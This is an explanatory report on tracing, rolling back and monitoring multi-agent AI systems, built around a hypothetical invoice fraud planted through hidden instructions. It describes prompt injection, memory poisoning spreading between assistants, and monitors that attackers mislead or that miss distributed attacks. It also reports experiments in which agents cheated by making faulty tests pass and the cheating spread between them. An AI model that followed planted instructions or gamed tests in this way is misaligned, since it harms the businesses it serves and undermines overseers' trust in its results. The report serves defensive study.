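Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the surrounding software shortens long histories, a step called compaction. One type of OpenAI session clears the stored history and replaces it with the compacted version. Cloudflare's *Sessions* keeps the original messages in the database and substitutes the summary only when the agent reads the history. An investigator would be much more likely to find the hidden instruction with Cloudflare's approach, unless a trace had kept a copy.

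A summary can also lose rules. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction methods kept on average only 17% of users' constraints, while extracting the constraints separately preserved most of them. If Maria had told the planning agent to phone suppliers before paying a new account, the agent might no longer have that instruction by the time it reached the dishonest invoice.

Merging memories can similarly obscure where a claim came from. "An invoice gives a new account for this supplier" can become "this supplier's account is the following", which sounds like an established fact. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model produced memories that sounded more authoritative than their sources justified. Storing a label of the source's authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

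Shah and Kathrotia propose that the software around the agent write a record whenever state moves from one place to another. They identify eight such transfers, including reading a document, merging memories and calling a tool. Four others matter most for the questions in this section:

| Transfer | What to record | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Which identifiers and user constraints survived, and where the full text is | Whether the instruction to phone suppliers survived |
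| Writing to memory | The source and how far to trust it, the writer, and the result of any check | The reading agent took the account from an invoice, and nobody confirmed it |
| Handover to another agent | The task, the permissions, and the sources of the data passed on | The planning agent's payment request relies on that unconfirmed account |
| Rollback and resumption | Which versions of the files, conversation and memory came back, and which outside actions had already happened | The bank has already sent the money |

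The records form a chain of fingerprints, like the audit log in the invoice case, and the agent can't write to them. Ordinary code can do most of the checking, for instance by comparing the account numbers before and after compaction. Checking whether a reworded rule still means the same requires a model, and hidden text could mislead that model too. If a summary is labelled with the lowest trust level of anything in it, a single invoice from outside makes the whole summary untrusted. Summarising trusted and untrusted material separately avoids this.

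Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 runs, half of which had a planted fault. The full records revealed 118 of the 120 faults and raised no false alarms. Traces in OpenTelemetry's format revealed 28 and raised 42 false alarms, while a log of tool calls alone revealed 20. When the researchers removed the information about where data came from, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

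The planted faults were of the kinds the records are designed to reveal. One group of faults, for example, involved reusing an approval after a rollback, and the records count how often agents have used each approval. The result shows that these fields are enough to diagnose such faults, but not what share of real failures they would reveal. The 120 honest runs are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%. Storage and writing time are less of an obstacle, since the records averaged 524 bytes and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond, excluding any checks by a model.

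### One approval, two payments

Suppose Maria approves a payment of €4,800, the paying agent sends it, and the program crashes before it saves the next checkpoint. The latest checkpoint still shows the payment as approved but unsent, so when the run resumes, the agent pays again. Wu and colleagues produced a double payment of this kind in an invoice workflow built with LangGraph. Recording the payment before sending it doesn't solve the problem, because a crash between the two steps leaves a payment that the records show as made although the bank never received it.

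The same thing can happen without a crash. A single-use permission token may not prevent this, because an agent that gets no reply from the bank may ask for a new token, and the server may issue one for the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make such repeat requests, giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions and leaving the result of each uncertain. In 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous reply and 24% after a handover or restart. Every run had an uncertain outcome, so the rate across all payments would be much lower.

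Xu and colleagues prevent the repetition with a lasting record of the approval, which works as follows for a single payment:

1. The record ties Maria's approval to one exact action and to the number of times agents may carry it out.
2. Before paying, the software marks the approval as in use and creates a fixed key, which it sends to the bank with the payment order.
3. If the outcome is unclear, the software sends the order again with the same key. The bank recognises the key and returns the earlier result without paying twice.
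4. Once the bank confirms, the software marks the approval as spent.

This design allowed no duplicate payments in the tests, including 12,000 in which the researchers stopped programs partway through and restarted them. A central server that kept the same records did equally well, so a company doesn't need a new kind of token. But the bank has to honour the key, and the software has to recognise two differently written requests as the same action. General matching missed 13.9% of equivalent requests, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%.

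The approval record must also survive a rollback. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that splits its run in two to compare suppliers for one laptop. If the two runs are merged carelessly, the agent could pay both suppliers. The proposed workflow authorises one purchase and records the authorisation where restoring a checkpoint doesn't delete it.

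A more cautious rule is to continue only when a saved record confirms how the previous step ended. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested this rule in 540 normal and interrupted runs, and no later work started without a valid result. When a program stopped after making a change but before saving the final record, the work stayed on hold. This seems right for payments, although someone then has to ask the bank whether the payment went through.

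Resuming from a checkpoint also may not reproduce the original run. *SecondChance* (2026) treats restoring a checkpoint and replaying a finished run as separate operations, because a replay can diverge, for instance at a command that depends on the network. Wu and colleagues restored a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs across five frameworks. In 68% of the runs, repeating the later steps changed the result in a way that mattered for the task. In 67%, the checkpoint omitted internal state that the later steps needed. Many of these are probably ordinary errors rather than security problems, since they count any state that could change a task's outcome as relevant to security.

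Only 2.3% of the runs left behind an action on an outside service that the restored agent had no record of. But few of the test tasks involved such actions, which an agent that makes payments takes constantly. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests that an agent can reuse a saved result as long as nothing the task read has changed since. The planning agent's old payment plan would fail this test as soon as someone corrected the supplier file.

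### Does corrupted memory spread?

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by placing one malicious instruction in something an agent read, then giving the agent ordinary tasks in later sessions. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, as the share of runs in which the agent followed the instruction in at least one later session.

| Memory system | Basic instruction | Instruction tuned to the memory system | Varied tasks, with about 50 earlier conversations in memory |
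|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

Every system was vulnerable in at least some conditions, but storing an instruction often did no harm. Graphiti stored the basic instruction in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions. Mem0 stored it in 61% of runs, possibly because it extracts facts and discards much of the rest. The risk was lower when memory held more old conversations, since the system could retrieve those instead of the instruction. Companies that test an agent with an empty memory may therefore overestimate the risk.

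An agent that retrieved the instruction also sometimes copied it into new memory entries, so deleting only the original entry would have left the copies in place. With the tuned instruction, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved corrupted content got at least some of it from these newer entries, depending on the system. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested one agent at a time, so their results concern spread across sessions, not between agents. They did not evaluate defences.

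*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) did find spread between agents. Its researchers simulated 36 groups of three to 12 people, each with a personal assistant. The assistants had private memories and could not message one another, but their users exchanged files. One corrupted file reached the memories of this share of assistants on average:

| Model | Assistants affected | Runs in which it spread beyond the assistants that read the original file |
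|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three corrupted files, 60% to 100% of the assistants were affected. One file written by an assistant kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps. Resetting an assistant's memory did not end the outbreak, because the next corrupted file could affect that assistant again.

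The test conditions favoured the attacker. All assistants in a simulation used the same model, and the researchers tuned the attack to each model. The main version of the attack also relied on the assistants' access to an outside service, and the software running the assistants did not screen what they saved to memory. A company can change the last two conditions by restricting where agents may send files and checking memories before saving them. One ready-made classifier flagged every corrupted memory from the main attack, but it also flagged four of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions.

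Agents within a company often share memory directly. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a corrupted private memory can enter a shared store and influence an agent that never saw the original source. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) measures spread as the share of agents whose prompts received a corrupted entry, and persistence as the share of corrupted entries still active after a quiet period. This distinction is useful in a clean-up because an entry that no agent has used for months can still be in the store.

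There is much less evidence on how corrupted memory spreads between agents than on how it affects single agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* reviewed 22 attack studies with public code or data and found that they mostly tested single agents. The simulations show that corrupted memory can spread, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in companies.

### Undoing the invoice theft

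If the company discovers the theft and restores all three agents to checkpoints from just before the fraudulent invoice arrived, the money will still be in the thief's account. If the agents run on LangGraph, the supplier file will still contain the false account number, because the file is stored outside the checkpoint. And if the invoice is still in the queue, the reading agent will read the hidden instruction again and may follow it again.

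Restoring the supplier file as well wouldn't be enough. The planning agent may have saved the account number in its long-term memory, a summary may repeat it, and a subsidiary's agent may have copied it into its own file. An agent could put the number back in the supplier file from any of these. Restoring the paying agent to a point between Maria's approval and the payment could even cause a new payment.

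Yang and colleagues write in their survey of multi-agent security that "containment is not recovery". They say that recovery requires finding everything derived from the attack, withdrawing any authority that other agents inherited from it, repairing the stored state, and verifying that the system is secure again. In the work they surveyed, researchers evaluated recovery less directly than prevention and containment, so a defence that stops an attack from spreading may come with little evidence about how to repair what the attack has already changed.

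For the invoice company, those steps might look like this:

1. Pause payments and remove the invoice from the queue.
2. Ask the bank to recall the money.
3. Use the provenance records to find every file, memory and summary that took the account number from the invoice, and search separately for the number itself.
4. Phone the supplier, enter the correct account, and delete or correct the copies.
5. Cancel any unused approvals that relied on the false account.
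6. Prepare a payment to the supplier without sending it, and check which account the agents choose.

Searching for the number would miss a memory such as "this supplier's new bank details need no further checks", which contains no number but could help another thief. To find that entry, the company needs a record of its source. Without one, it may have to discard everything the three agents have stored since the invoice arrived and rebuild it from confirmed data.

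Restoring all of an agent's files and memories can still leave traces of a cancelled step on the server that runs the model. Servers often keep intermediate results from text they have processed so that they don't have to process it again. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, results left over from a cancelled step changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding those results from the restored conversation fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly where a server keeps one session open across the rollback. A company that uses a model through a vendor may be unable to check this, but it can start a new session.

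### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

Investigators want long histories, but data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR forbid companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Stored state can contain the same personal data as full-text traces, and long-term memory may keep it for much longer.

Expiry settings can easily delete the evidence behind a memory while keeping the memory itself. When a LangGraph thread expires, the default action, according to LangChain, is to delete the whole thread, including its runs and checkpoints. Long-term memories are stored separately. With a two-week limit on threads and none on memories, the invoice company would keep the false account number but lose the evidence a week before the supplier called. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the parts of a session that contributed to a memory as long as that memory exists.

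This could mean keeping a conversation for years because of one remembered fact. It seems better to give memories an expiry date too, and to replace important ones with confirmed records. Once someone has confirmed the supplier's account by phone and entered it in the company's books, the agents no longer need their own memory of it.

A company can also store data in a less readable form. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed fingerprints, which only someone with the key can compute. An investigator who has the key and knows the thief's account number could compute its fingerprint and search the log for it, but someone who stole only the log couldn't read the account numbers. The fingerprints are still personal data for a company that holds the key. They also don't reveal what a hidden instruction told the agent to do, so the company still needs to keep the full text for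 a while and have a way to suspend deletion when it suspects an attack.

Provenance records can serve privacy as well as security. If a former employee asks the company to erase her data, it can use the same records that trace a false account number to find the memories and summaries that mention her, which would remain if it deleted only the original conversation. A later rollback could restore her data from an old checkpoint, so the company needs to keep a list of completed deletions and repeat them after every restoration.

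## Can defenders search across agents for a coordinated attack?

A company can search across its own agents if it keeps compatible records of them in one place. It usually can't search agents run by others, although a model provider can look for links between its customers' accounts. In simulations, detectors that compare many accounts have caught attacks that single-session monitors missed. These detectors also raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. Researchers have published few results from real deployments.

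### Why each agent's records can look normal

In the earlier example, a company's four subsidiaries each received one dishonest invoice. Each subsidiary's monitor has access to only one change of bank details, which looks ordinary. Only a comparison of all four reveals the shared account number. A stricter monitor wouldn't solve this, because if it flagged every change, the company would still have to find the four dishonest ones among all the legitimate ones.

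*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes most safeguards for agents as memoryless because they judge each message in isolation. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem in companies that give each agent a separate monitor. Each monitor may count too few violations to raise an alert, even when the total across all agents would clearly justify one.

In their survey of multi-agent security, Yang and colleagues argue that a defence can't reliably detect a failure if it can't observe the relevant interaction, and that a wider view often has less detail. A local monitor may keep a full history of one agent and its neighbours, while a global monitor may cover the whole system through coarse logs. If the invoice company's global monitor receives only tool names and times, it will show four ordinary calls to the supplier-file tool. The local monitors have the account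 numbers but can't compare them. To find the match, the company needs to search the account numbers from all four subsidiaries together.

Even then, a match doesn't prove an attack. Yang and colleagues point out that agents can behave alike because they share a model, prompt or source of information, and that investigators may struggle to tell this apart from deliberate coordination.

Researchers have studied attacks that build up across sessions much less than attacks within one session. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent system they concern and how quickly the threat takes effect. No benchmark in the survey tested threats that build up across sessions. Chu coded the papers alone, and the search ended in April 2026. That month, Azarafrooz released a benchmark for these threats. It covers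 26 types of attack and includes 12 scenarios that a detector can't recognise from any one session.

### What a search needs

The query that would reveal the four changes is simple. It lists every change to a supplier's bank details in the past three months, groups the changes by new account number, and shows any account that appears more than once. The company needs six things to run it:

| Need | In the invoice case |
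|---|---|
| Common identifiers | All four subsidiaries write account numbers the same way and give each agent a distinct name |
| Compatible formats | The query can find the new account number in every record |
| Synchronised times | The investigator can put file changes and payments in the right order |
| A central store, or one search over several stores | The query reaches all four subsidiaries |
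| Sufficient retention | The oldest change is still on record when a supplier complains |
| Permission to query | The investigator may read all four subsidiaries' records |

Identifiers that connect the steps of one task are useful, but they aren't enough to find an attack spread across separate tasks. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes software that combines records of agents with records of the computers they run on. Exact request IDs can establish that two systems recorded the same request, and without them the match is weaker. *MAS-Lab* (2026) uses correlation IDs to join events from several agents into one trace. But the four invoices started four separate tasks, so they share no request ID. Only the account number connects them, and OpenTelemetry's default settings leave it out of traces.

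Storing account numbers as keyed fingerprints would protect them, but all four subsidiaries would have to use the same key. With different keys, the same number would produce four different fingerprints and the query would find nothing.

Logs can also lack timestamps. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic monitor. The logs never included timestamps and rarely included approvals. From such logs, an investigator could find the shared account number but not which subsidiary the thief reached first. Clocks that disagree by a few minutes can also obscure the order of events, though less severely, because agents can change a file and make a payment within seconds.

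### Where can a company run the search?

A company has three main options. A framework's dashboard, such as OpenAI's for traces, shows runs that the framework has recorded. A platform's console covers the agents that run on that platform. A security-log system, often called a SIEM (security information and event management), collects records from many kinds of software so that analysts can search them and set alerts. Products differ, but each type has typical strengths and gaps:

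| Need | Framework dashboard | Platform console | Security-log system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common identifiers | Trace IDs link one run, and the application names the agents | The platform can name its own agents consistently | Only the identifiers that the sources send |
| Compatible formats | For runs recorded in its own format | For agents on the platform | The company may have to translate fields |
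| Synchronised times | Depends on the computers that run the agents | Easier, because one operator runs the agents | Can add an arrival time, which may be later than the event |
| Central store | For agents that report to it | For agents on the platform | For every source the company connects |
| Retention | Depends partly on the vendor | Depends partly on the vendor | The company usually decides |
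| Permission to query | Staff with access to the project | Staff with access to the company's account | Staff the company authorises |

All three could search across a company's agents, but only the security-log system is meant to search across vendors. It can't recover details that a vendor never exported. If one subsidiary's platform sends the tool's name without the account number, the query will find three changes instead of four.

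None of the three normally lets a company search another customer's records. For access to those records, the company depends on what the other customers agree to share, as in Reid and colleagues' federated and open tiers.

A company can test its own set-up before an attack by having one agent at each subsidiary handle a harmless test record containing the same invented account number, then checking whether one query finds all four records. If the query misses one, the company probably has a gap in its exports, formats, retention or permissions.

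### What can a model provider see?

Model providers can see more activity than their customers can, because agents from many companies send requests to the same models. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which Anthropic identified misuse of Claude Code by combining evidence from separate sessions. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a later Anthropic report on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

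According to Khilar, providers first try to link accounts through network, payment and device data. A company that only uses the model has none of this data about other customers. The providers' reports show that linking accounts can work, but not how often it fails, because a provider can only count the operations it has found.

Anthropic has also described Clio, a tool for studying how people use its models while protecting their privacy. Clio groups similar conversations so staff can see overall patterns without reading the conversations. This can reveal coordinated misuse. Brown and colleagues consider regrouping all past conversations too slow and expensive for live monitoring, so a tool like Clio is better suited to periodic reviews than to stopping an attack in progress.

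Suppose the four fraudulent invoices had gone to four unrelated companies whose agents all used one provider's model. Each company would see one change of bank details. The provider would have received all four invoices in prompts, but could notice the shared account number only if it keeps the text, its contracts allow the analysis, and it monitors for such matches. If two of the companies used another provider, each provider would have received only two of the invoices.

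The provider also lacks information that the companies have. It doesn't know whether anyone phoned the supplier, and it sees the supplier files and bank payments only if an agent includes them in a prompt. The companies can't query the provider's records, so they would need the provider to warn them.

### Linking accounts by what they ask

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts as they arrive:

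1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a score for how suspicious it is.
2. Software adds the request to a group of similar requests from other sessions and accounts.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together.
4. The model decides whether they belong to one attack, and the system allows or refuses the new request.

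Comparing a request with a summary of each group takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. Few requests reach the third step, and the system added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

The researchers tested the monitor on cyberattacks split across separate accounts. They mixed these with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations from existing collections of coding and web tasks.

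| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped at both levels of traffic, but both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer. The false alarms would also be a burden, because a rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in a stream with 272 attack conversations. Attacks probably make up far less than 1% of conversations on real services. The traffic was simulated, so these rates may not hold for a provider's customers.

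Khilar explains that false alarms are hard to avoid because ordinary users also act alike. A homework deadline can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems, and a company's scripts can send similar prompts from several accounts. A provider can recognise a coordinated operation only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week.

This sets a mathematical limit. Suppose a group of ordinary users whose requests look exactly like the attackers' appears in a share *π* of weeks. The detector can't tell the two groups apart, so it flags the ordinary group as often as it would flag the attackers. If it detects the attackers with probability *p*, it raises a false alarm in at least a share *πp* of weeks. A provider that accepts false alarms in at most a share *α* of weeks therefore has

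*p* ≤ *α* / *π*.

If such groups appear in one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the chance of detecting the attackers in a given week is at most 10%. No algorithm that uses only the text of the requests can exceed this limit, so the provider needs other evidence, such as payment data.

Khilar also tested detectors by adding simulated distillation to real chat traffic. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million messages, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks of traffic. The main detectors caught straightforward operations in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that covered one account at a time caught almost none in the earlier weeks.

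The test was easier than a provider's real task because the distillers controlled at least 14% of the accounts in each sample. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector both found them reliably and kept false alarms low. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be a share of 0.05%. The detectors also mistook legitimate work for distillation. When Khilar simulated ordinary groups running a standard maths test from several accounts, one detector flagged them in about 80% of weeks.

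The results were much better when Khilar started from accounts already known to be involved. Given 30% of an operation's accounts, the method found 96% to 100% of all its accounts. However, Khilar set the thresholds using the test data and supplied the number of accounts to find, neither of which a real investigator could do. Even so, searching outward from a known case seems more promising than looking for unknown attacks. Once a supplier calls, the invoice investigator has a known case and can search for the thief's account number.

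### Detectors that follow agents' interactions

Other researchers look for harmful agents inside one multi-agent system. Many represent the system as an interaction graph, with a point for each agent and a line for each exchange of messages, and look for agents whose messages or position in the graph seem unusual. *G-Safeguard* (2025) tested an early version of this approach on agents arranged in chains, trees, stars and random networks, and found that its detector could work on larger systems without retraining.

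Laboratory tests can make these detectors look more practical than they are. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) evaluated its detector mainly on sets of questions and always labelled the three most unusual agents as attackers. In a company where all agents are honest, this rule would produce three false alarms every time. *SAIGuard* (2026) used synthetic traces to compare its detector with six others. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that evaluations of G-Safeguard and similar methods focus on prompt injection, poisoned tools and malicious agents. These evaluations don't focus on faults such as outdated stored state, so a company can't use them to tell how often a detector would mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

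*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 methods for detecting such faults on 17,180 actions by agents solving puzzles together. About a fifth of the actions contained errors. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct action. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the detector learned from | Best method | AUROC |
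|---|---|---|
| No labelled examples | A Gemma language model | 0.60 |
| Correct actions only | DOMINANT, a graph method | 0.70 |
| A small share of labelled errors | DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| Fully labelled examples | XGBoost, a method for tabular data | 0.88 |

Companies rarely have thousands of labelled errors, and they have even fewer labelled attacks. The methods were also slightly worse at detecting the first error in a chain than an isolated error. If the same applied to attacks, a detector might flag the invoice company's payment more easily than the change to the supplier file that caused it.

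A trace of the whole system provides more evidence than agents' messages alone. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, which combines agents' messages and tool calls with the operating system's records of programs, files and network connections. AScope joins related events into paths, and a language model checks whether the paths fit the user's request and the system's security rules.

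In ten multi-agent attack scenarios the researchers built, AScope found 55 of the 72 agents, files and other items involved, with two false detections. It recovered 13 of the 23 attack paths. G-Safeguard did very poorly on the same scenarios, and only 6.5% of the items it flagged were malicious. The comparison is harsh on G-Safeguard because it analyses messages between agents, and many of the items were probably files or programs.

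The researchers also ran AScope on 645 published traces without operating-system records. It detected 98.6% of successful attacks but flagged 22.7% of the other traces. A simpler detector, AlignmentCheck, detected the same share of attacks but flagged only 9.8% of the other traces. Those traces also contained malicious instructions, but the attacks failed, so these rates don't show how often either detector would flag ordinary work.

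Whether a detector needs a graph seems to depend on the task. AScope's F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, fell from 85.3% to 21.9% without the graph. But in *EAIR* (2026), an AI auditor found all 44 planted risks in records of company agents, whether it received a labelled graph, a plain one or none. The tasks differ in difficulty, as AScope had to pick out individual items from about 2,000 log entries per scenario, while EAIR's auditor had to recognise the planted risk and explain how it arose. A company might therefore not need a graph to recognise that something went wrong in a short run, but a graph could help in a long one.

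*ADR* (2026) reports results from a detector in use at a company. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be true and 49% to be false. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had caused them. Many false alerts came from complicated but legitimate sessions, such as analysing a large codebase. These results are evidence that such alerts can be worth reading, but each alert concerned a single session, so they don't show how well a company can find an attack spread over several agents.

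### Misconduct can cluster without an attacker

Agents that break the same rule may look like a coordinated attack even if nobody planned one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models to test whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report any problem they couldn't solve. Agents that made the faulty test pass anyway were counted as cheating.

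In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. On the first problem, where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

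These experiments suggest that an investigator who finds one agent that has broken a rule should probably check the agents that saw its work before checking the rest. To do so, she needs a record of what each agent read as well as what it wrote. The experiments don't test attack detection, because no attacker coordinated the agents and Vaid didn't measure whether a monitor could find the cheaters from their logs.

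Blocking the original action may not stop the spread. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. A company might have to remove rejected work from shared records while keeping a copy for investigators, but Vaid didn't test whether removing it would help.

The size of the effect depended on the model and the task. All agents in the large networks used GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of them cheated on their second problem. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The 44% and 2% figures are therefore not a general rule about how misconduct spreads through companies' agents.

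### Four true alerts among fifty-four

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a company's agents complete 50,000 runs a day, four of which belong to an attack. The detector flags all four, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. That gives about

50,000 × 0.001 = 50 false alerts,

so the share of alerts that are true is

4 / (4 + 50) ≈ 7%.

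If each alert takes an analyst 20 minutes, the 54 daily alerts take 18 hours to review. For half the alerts to be true, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.008%. At the 1.47% rate in Brown and colleagues' simulation, it would get about 735 false alerts a day.

A further check can filter out some of these alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates conventional security alerts, such as those for password guessing and unauthorised access. The agent rejected 73.4% of false alerts and kept 97.1% of true ones. If it did equally well here, about 13 false alerts and nearly all of the four true ones would remain, so about 23% of those left would be true. Human analysts typically reject 70% to 80% of false alerts but miss more true ones, according to the same benchmark. Neither estimate covers attacks spread across agents, where the evidence in any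 one alert may look harmless.

Comparing the alerts with each other could help more. Fifty-four alerts form 1,431 pairs, which software can check for shared details almost instantly. A shared detail must be rare to suggest a connection, because many harmless runs will use the same model and tools. If four alerts contain the same newly entered account number, an analyst should look at them first.

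Such a match can be innocent. All four subsidiaries may buy from one supplier that has changed banks, or four different suppliers may have sold their unpaid invoices to the same finance company, which collects the payments in one account. The search leaves only a few changes to check, and someone can do that by phoning the suppliers.

The company should regularly run the account-number query on every recorded change of bank details, not only on those that triggered alerts, since the monitors at the four subsidiaries may not have flagged any of them. There are far fewer of these changes than agent runs, so even a broad query should return a manageable list.

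### Should one store hold everything?

Putting every prompt, message and tool result in one store makes them easier to search, but it also lets an attacker steal them all from one place. Yang and colleagues warn that a monitoring system with a broad view can concentrate sensitive data and control. An attacker who takes over the system that collects the records may also be able to hide activity from everyone who relies on that system.

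Staff can misuse a central store too. An analyst investigating payments has no reason to read every conversation between employees and their agents. The company can limit misuse by restricting analysts to particular fields, logging their queries, and requiring a second person's approval to open full text.

It might be safer for the invoice company to leave full records with each subsidiary and send only a few fields to a central index. For every change of bank details, the index could hold the time, the agent's identity, the supplier, and a keyed fingerprint of the new account number. The company could still find accounts that appear more than once, and it would open the invoices only after a match.

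The index supports only the searches the company planned for. If the four invoices used different accounts but contained the same unusual sentence, investigators would miss the connection using the index but might find it by searching the full text. The company could reduce this risk by keeping full text at the subsidiaries for a few months and letting investigators search all of it when they have a specific reason.

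A language model that searches the records also needs protection, since it may read the same hidden instructions that misled the original agents. Over two months, testers tried to mislead the model that compares accounts in Brown and colleagues' monitor by inserting false information into its input. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). A company should therefore not let such a model delete records or close an investigation by itself. Simple queries, such as the one for repeated account numbers, can run in ordinary code, which doesn't follow instructions in an invoice.

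## How many organisations report having these controls?

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, about half of companies said they traced their agents' sessions or could produce an audit trail. Between a third and just over half said they gave agents their own identities, and about a fifth said they had an up-to-date inventory. These numbers are rough because vendors with a commercial interest in the results paid for most of the surveys, and a change in a question's wording can shift the answer by more than 40 percentage points. The headline figures don't cover rolling back stored state or searching across agents.

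### Who answered and who paid

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit whose members include security practitioners and companies, ran four of the surveys online. A vendor paid for each one and helped write the questions, and the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Strata commissioned a survey on agent identity, for which Cloud Security Alliance (2026) describes this arrangement. The alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives more results from that survey. Zenity commissioned the survey in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and Token Security commissioned the one that Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in April. Aembit commissioned the fourth, which Baron (2026) reports in full in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*.

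Teleport (2026) and Arkose Labs used outside firms to survey security leaders, and the firm Arkose used belongs to a marketing company. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran a survey for Cequence Security. Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the sample, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) gives the results in more detail. Gravitee (2026) commissioned a survey of technology executives. The survey for LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* was open to the public for two weeks.

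| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Date | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | Identity software | Sept–Oct 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Agent security | Sept and Nov 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals |
| LangChain | Agent development and monitoring tools | Nov–Dec 2025 | 1,340 people, 63% in technology, 49% at firms with under 100 staff |
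| Teleport | Identity for infrastructure | Dec 2025 | 205 security and infrastructure leaders |
| Baron for Aembit | Identity for agents and other software | Jan 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token | Agent identity security | Jan 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals |
| Arkose Labs | Bot and fraud detection | Feb 2026 | 300 leaders, mostly at large companies |
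| Gravitee | Agent and API management | Published 2026 | 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents |
| Cequence Security with EMA | API and agent security | Published Aug 2026 | 202 leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more staff |

Arkose gives a margin of error of ±5.6 points. The standard formula for a random sample of 300 gives nearly the same:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 0.057.

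This covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not the possibility that people who worry about agents are more willing to answer a survey about them.

Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. In LangChain's survey, 57% of respondents had agents in production, compared with 95 of 1,837 (about 5%) in Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025). Different definitions of "agent" may explain part of the gap, but LangChain makes tools for building agents, so its survey probably attracted people who were already building them.

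An academic study would be a useful check on what vendors report, but security controls were not the main subject of *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). The study drew on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews with teams that build agents. Its research questions cover what agents are used for, how teams build and evaluate them, and what makes this hard.

### The figures by control

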